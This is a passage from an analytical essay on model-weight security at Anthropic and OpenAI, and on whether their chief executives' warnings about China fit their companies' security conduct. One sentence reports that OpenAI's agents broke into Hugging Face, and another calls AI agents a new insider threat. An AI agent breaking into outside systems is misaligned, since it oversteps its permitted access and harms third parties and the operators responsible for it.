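Outside experts have proposed several bargains in which companies would get something in return for better security. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given security level. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington combine faster permits and easier financing for AI infrastructure with a partnership to improve its security. The Cipher Brief proposes that the president designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with one federal agency responsible for helping to protect it. These bargains would lower the price of security for the companies, so by the earlier calculation, smaller cuts in the chance of theft would be worth paying for.

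### Whether better AI will protect the weights

A company could also argue that moving faster improves security, because more capable AI will be the best defense against hackers and slowing down would delay it. The company has each new model before anyone else does and can use it to search its own software for flaws. Anthropic has shown that this can work with Firefox, and OpenAI has shown it in tests of Astra on software like its own.

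Attackers may benefit sooner, though. Nevo points out that they can use a new tool against existing flaws immediately, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate before installing anything on critical systems. The tools also become available to attackers quickly. In May 2025, Thiergart said that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet.

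AI can find flaws in code, help rewrite old programs and watch network traffic, but it can't do much about a bribed engineer, a tampered chip or a break-in at a data center. RAND warns that extra protection against one type of attack does not make up for gaps in protection against another, because a thief needs only one way in. AI also creates new ways in, because companies now give AI agents access to their internal systems. Thiergart thinks companies should treat those agents as a new type of insider threat.

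The model that could best defend a company's weights is also the one a thief most wants. If China steals it before the company has fixed the flaws the model can find, Chinese hackers can use it to find the same flaws. A company that relies on AI for protection would therefore have to use a new model to improve its own security before using it to speed up research. That would also delay the research, though probably by much less than 10% over two years.

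## In what sense the words and the conduct conflict

The objection's last step is that the executives' words conflict with their companies' conduct. This could mean that Amodei and Altman contradict themselves, that they neglect something their own goal requires, or that they don't believe what they say about China. Each charge needs different evidence. The record best supports the charge of neglect, and it doesn't show that either man is insincere.

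### Three kinds of inconsistency

A contradiction is a set of statements that cannot all be true. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of someone who thinks he is a great cook, thinks great cooks never overcook eggs, and knows he has just overcooked some. To prove a contradiction, a critic needs statements from about the same time that use words in the same sense. Leaving out a subject or changing one's mind isn't a contradiction.

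A means-end failure happens when someone pursues a goal but doesn't do what he believes the goal requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts this as a failure only if the person intends the end, believes he won't achieve it unless he intends the means now, and still doesn't intend the means. A new doctoral student who doesn't yet intend to submit her final paperwork isn't failing in this way, because she can trust herself to do it when the time comes.

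These conditions concern what the person believes, even if the belief is false. Someone who wants a gin and tonic may pour petrol into her glass, thinking it is gin. She is mistaken, but her intention fits her goal and her beliefs. The same is true of an executive who wrongly thinks his company's security is good enough.

Insincerity means professing a belief that one doesn't hold. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so critics infer it from conduct.

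| Charge | What a critic has to show | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Statements from about the same time that cannot all be true | A change of mind, or words used in different senses |
| Means-end failure | The executive wanted the lead, thought strong security necessary for it now, and did not pursue it | A belief that something else would protect the lead, or that there was still time |
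| Insincerity | Conduct much likelier from someone who does not believe in the race | Ordinary reasons why a believer would act the same way |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways a person can escape a means-end failure: adopt the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. Philosophers discuss a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he must kill his rival to do so. He can be consistent without committing murder, because he can give up power instead. Similarly, a critic who proved a means-end failure at an AI company would not have shown that the company must secure its weights. The company could instead stop using the race to justify its speed, or conclude that chip controls protect the lead well enough.

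The philosopher Joseph Raz has noted that cases that meet every condition may be very rare. An executive who thinks China might never seriously try to steal his company's weights could aim for a lead without strong security and not be strictly incoherent. Most real cases are a matter of degree, so the practical question is whether a company did enough, given the risk its own chief executive described.

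### Hypocrisy and selective emphasis

Hypocrisy is a moral charge against someone who pretends to a commitment, or who holds other people to a standard and excuses himself. An executive who sincerely wants strong security but keeps putting it off is failing to do what his own goal requires, but he isn't a hypocrite. An executive who argues publicly for the race while privately thinking it is nonsense, and who guards his weights very well to keep up appearances, is a hypocrite even though his words and conduct match.

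Aschenbrenner comes close to the moral charge in Situational Awareness (2024), where he writes that selling the secrets directly to the Chinese Communist Party "would at least be more honest". He was writing about the leading labs in general and named neither Amodei nor Altman.

Selective emphasis is a milder fault, in which everything a speaker says may be true but he leaves out whatever would burden him or weaken his case. Chhabra told senators in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He may be right, but Anthropic has more control over its own weights than over chips. Five months later, Anthropic's paper on 2028 described America's task as deciding "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up", but poorly guarded weights would also make it easier.

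Amodei continued to emphasize chips after he proposed mandatory weight security in June 2026. On July 27 he called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help Chinese developers, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Axios' short summary doesn't mention weight theft, though his full statement may.

### Why weak security says little about belief

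Suppose a critic starts with no view and puts the chance that an executive is insincere about China at 50%. Suppose also that the chance of weak security is 60% at a sincere executive's company, because competition and the difficulty of the task hold sincere executives back too, and 90% at an insincere executive's company. Out of 100 sincere and 100 insincere executives, 60 and 90 would then run companies with weak security. Insincere executives make up 90 of those 150, so weak security raises the critic's estimate only from 50% to 60%.

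| Chance of weak security if sincere | Chance of weak security if insincere | Chance of insincerity, starting from 50% | Chance of insincerity, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 53% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 75% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 69% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is general. Weak security is strong evidence that an executive is insincere only if sincere executives' companies rarely have it, and they seem to have it often. Thiergart guessed in 2025 that most leading companies were between security levels SL2 and SL3, and she didn't limit this to companies whose chiefs talk about China. AI Lab Watch interprets the companies' published policies to mean that they plan to reach only SL3 or SL4, even for powerful AI.

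Governments also fail to keep secrets they badly want to keep, so a theft doesn't show that the owner didn't care. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property alone, and that China still stole many of the plans.

Three independent findings of weak security, each as strong as the first, would raise the 50% to about 77%. But a late upgrade, a narrow standard and a vague policy at the same company probably have a common cause, so together they help the critic less than that.

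### Amodei

Amodei came nearest to contradicting himself in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. He predicted that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. The next month, on ChinaTalk, he did not dispute Schneider's paraphrase of his earlier view that a state would succeed in stealing weights if that were its top priority. Together, these claims suggest that China could have the models without the chips to train them. They are consistent only if someone prevents the theft, which Amodei told Schneider was possible but didn't mention in the essay.

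He was also imprecise about what ASL-3, the stronger of Anthropic's security standards, would achieve. He told Schneider that it would stop capable thieves who did not work for a state. A month later he told the Council on Foreign Relations that models at that level would need security restrictions so that "the models won't be stolen". He had just described the danger of unskilled people building weapons, so he probably meant theft by such people.

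At the same event, Amodei said that his company's commitments had "held up pretty well". By then Anthropic had dropped its promise that a state could steal an ASL-3 model only at significant expense, and two months later it narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders. It changed both promises before they took effect, so Amodei can fairly say it had not broken them. Still, his audience would have found the assurance less comforting if they had known about the first change.

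The charge of means-end failure is stronger. Amodei told Schneider that he wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years, and that it might spend six months of that making its own models safe. He also said that a lot of the thinking behind Anthropic's security levels concerned competition with China. So he had the goal and thought that protection from state thieves was part of reaching it.

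He could reply that he didn't think it was needed yet. "If a model is not that powerful, then it's not concerning either way," he told Schneider, whether China stole the model or its developer published it. Aschenbrenner said much the same about GPT-4. This is a good defense of Anthropic's ordinary security in early 2025, but it doesn't cover preparation for stronger security. AI Lab Watch agrees that strong security wasn't necessary yet, but argues that a company can't start operating at SL5 on the day it needs to.

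From January 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic wasn't preparing its security at the pace that Amodei's account of the lead required. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and RAND had estimated that some SL5 measures could take about five years. Anthropic began its prototype of an isolated research environment in April 2026 and soon doubted that such networks were feasible within a year or two. Its March 2025 request for White House help with security is a partial defense, because Amodei thought the company couldn't stop a state alone. The company-wide security effort of April 2026 narrowed the gap further. The remaining conflict is that Anthropic recommends SL4 to the whole industry but won't commit to it unless others do.

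The evidence for insincerity is weakest for Anthropic. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities anywhere in the world, and no other leading AI company had done so. If a sincere company would give up those customers with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.25, a critic who was 60% confident that Anthropic was insincere after seeing its weak security should drop to about 43%. The ban also protects Anthropic's products by making distillation harder, so an insincere company might have imposed it too. Amodei's lobbying for chip controls against the government's wishes is harder to explain by self-interest.

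None of this affects whether Amodei is right about chips. An executive whose company has poor security can still make a sound argument for export controls, since the argument depends on how many chips China has. But a theft would undermine one step in the argument, because China could then have a top model despite having few chips.

After a theft, Amodei would still have good reason to want the chip controls, and perhaps a better reason than before. He told Schneider that a country with enough chips can "make model after model", whereas a theft provides only one. Without the controls, the thief could run the stolen model on a large scale and train its successors. A theft would do more damage to his hope that a temporary American lead could become a lasting one, and to his claim that chip controls are "the most important determinant" of who has powerful AI.

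### Altman

TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI signed an open letter with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta that warned against premature restrictions on open-weight models. Two years earlier, Altman had asked for defenses against the theft of model weights. These positions are compatible, although Axios described him as trying to occupy both sides of the debate over open models. A company can publish some models and keep others private, and only the private ones need protection from theft. The positions would conflict if OpenAI wanted to publish a model that it also considered essential to the American lead.

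A means-end failure is easier to test for in Altman's case than in Amodei's, because Altman wrote in his op-ed that the means was necessary. In *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, Lockwood quotes his sentence that American firms "need to craft robust security measures" so that the coalition keeps its lead in "current and future models". Altman thus left himself less room than Amodei to say that the danger lay in the future. He also wanted companies and the government to develop the measures "as quickly as possible".

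Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stricter AI laws, predicted that little would follow from Altman's op-ed. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), he agreed that AI companies needed better cybersecurity, but he called the safety part of Altman's agenda "vaporware" and said Altman was only asking for investments that would benefit his business.

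The prediction was too harsh about weight security. OpenAI tightened access to its research over the following year, but it was slow. In August 2026, two years after the op-ed, the company was still removing permanent high-level access to its systems, and it strengthened protection of Astra's weights only after tests showed how dangerous the model might be. That is a partial means-end failure when measured against "as quickly as possible". A more exact verdict isn't possible because neither the op-ed nor OpenAI's later policies specify which attackers the company should be able to stop.

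By spring 2025 Altman had stopped pressing Washington on weight theft, although OpenAI was reportedly tightening its own security. His fault in those months was more likely selective emphasis than hypocrisy, because a hypocrite would be expected to demand security loudly and neglect it at home. The emphasis suited OpenAI's business, which would benefit from faster construction and lighter rules but would have to pay for strict security standards.

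The best evidence for insincerity comes from OpenAI's lobbying rather than its security. According to Transformer, the *New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in government money to compete. An official eventually decided that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer also counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House, which invokes China in every proposal, including the one on copyright.

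This is more direct evidence of Altman's motives than a late security upgrade is. But it rests on one official's judgment of a pitch made seven years before the op-ed, and a person can use a danger to raise money and still believe in it. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns, while others want contracts and looser rules. The evidence makes it reasonable to suspect Altman somewhat more than Amodei, who has argued for restrictions that his own industry dislikes, but it doesn't establish what Altman believes.

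### Other explanations and what they predict

A sincere executive's company might have weak security for several reasons, and the reasons lead to different predictions about spending as models grow stronger.

| Explanation | What should happen to security spending as models grow stronger |
|---|---|
| Short-term commercial pressure | It rises with revenue and after competitors act, and slips when a launch is near |
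| Overconfidence | It grows slowly until an intrusion or a failed test, then jumps |
| Divided responsibility | It rises for defenses a company can build alone, while defenses against states wait for the government |
| Belief that the dangerous models lie in the future | It rises before each major advance and is highest before AI can do research by itself |
| Belief that stopping a state is hopeless | It rises until the company can stop criminals, then levels off |
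| Insincerity about China | It follows what protects products and reputation, however useful a model would be to a rival state |

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 after working at both companies, supports the first explanation. He says the companies put fast hiring of global talent ahead of serious vetting, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He also said he was 90% sure that Chinese spies already worked at both, but NDTV reports no evidence for that figure. *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reports that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. It also reports that researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, slightly more than Americans did. A company that vetted strictly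 could therefore lose many of its best candidates. Commercial pressure doesn't explain everything, since both companies gave up months of product or research work for security in 2026.

OpenAI's record fits overconfidence fairly well. Its largest security effort followed the discovery that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the Astra tests then prompted more work. Anthropic's April 2026 effort looks more like that of a company that expected the danger to come later, because its security team acted when it judged that the Mythos model would attract stronger attackers. But training had already been under way for about two months by then, and a company that had planned for the danger would have acted before training began.

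Divided responsibility could explain why Anthropic recommends SL4 for everyone but promises less itself. If this is the real reason, Anthropic will probably move quickly toward SL4 once Washington sets a common standard or offers the help that Amodei has asked for. If it then finds another reason to wait, that would suggest it was using the government as an excuse.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, uses "security doomers" to describe people who think stopping a state from stealing model weights is impossible or not worth the delay. He considers the view reasonable, since an attacker needs to succeed only once and the Stuxnet cyberattack reportedly cost around a billion dollars. He rejects it because he thinks preventing theft is sometimes worth the effort and weights are a good thing to protect. Amodei doesn't seem to be a doomer either,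 since he told Schneider that keeping models from states for two years was possible.

The way a company guards its unreleased models is the best evidence of whether its executives believe their China argument or use it as a slogan. As AI takes over more research, a company may keep its strongest model for its own use. A company that fears China should guard that model most of all, while one that mainly wants to protect its sales has less reason to spend heavily on securing a model it will never sell. OpenAI described special controls on unreleased weights in 2024, and Anthropic's isolation prototype copies its research environment. Both are mild evidence of sincerity, although a company may also protect an unreleased model because it plans to sell it later. Anthropic's figure of 5.2% of staff in security and related jobs dates from May 2025. To test these predictions, outsiders would need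 a series of such figures from both companies, ideally split between research systems and products.
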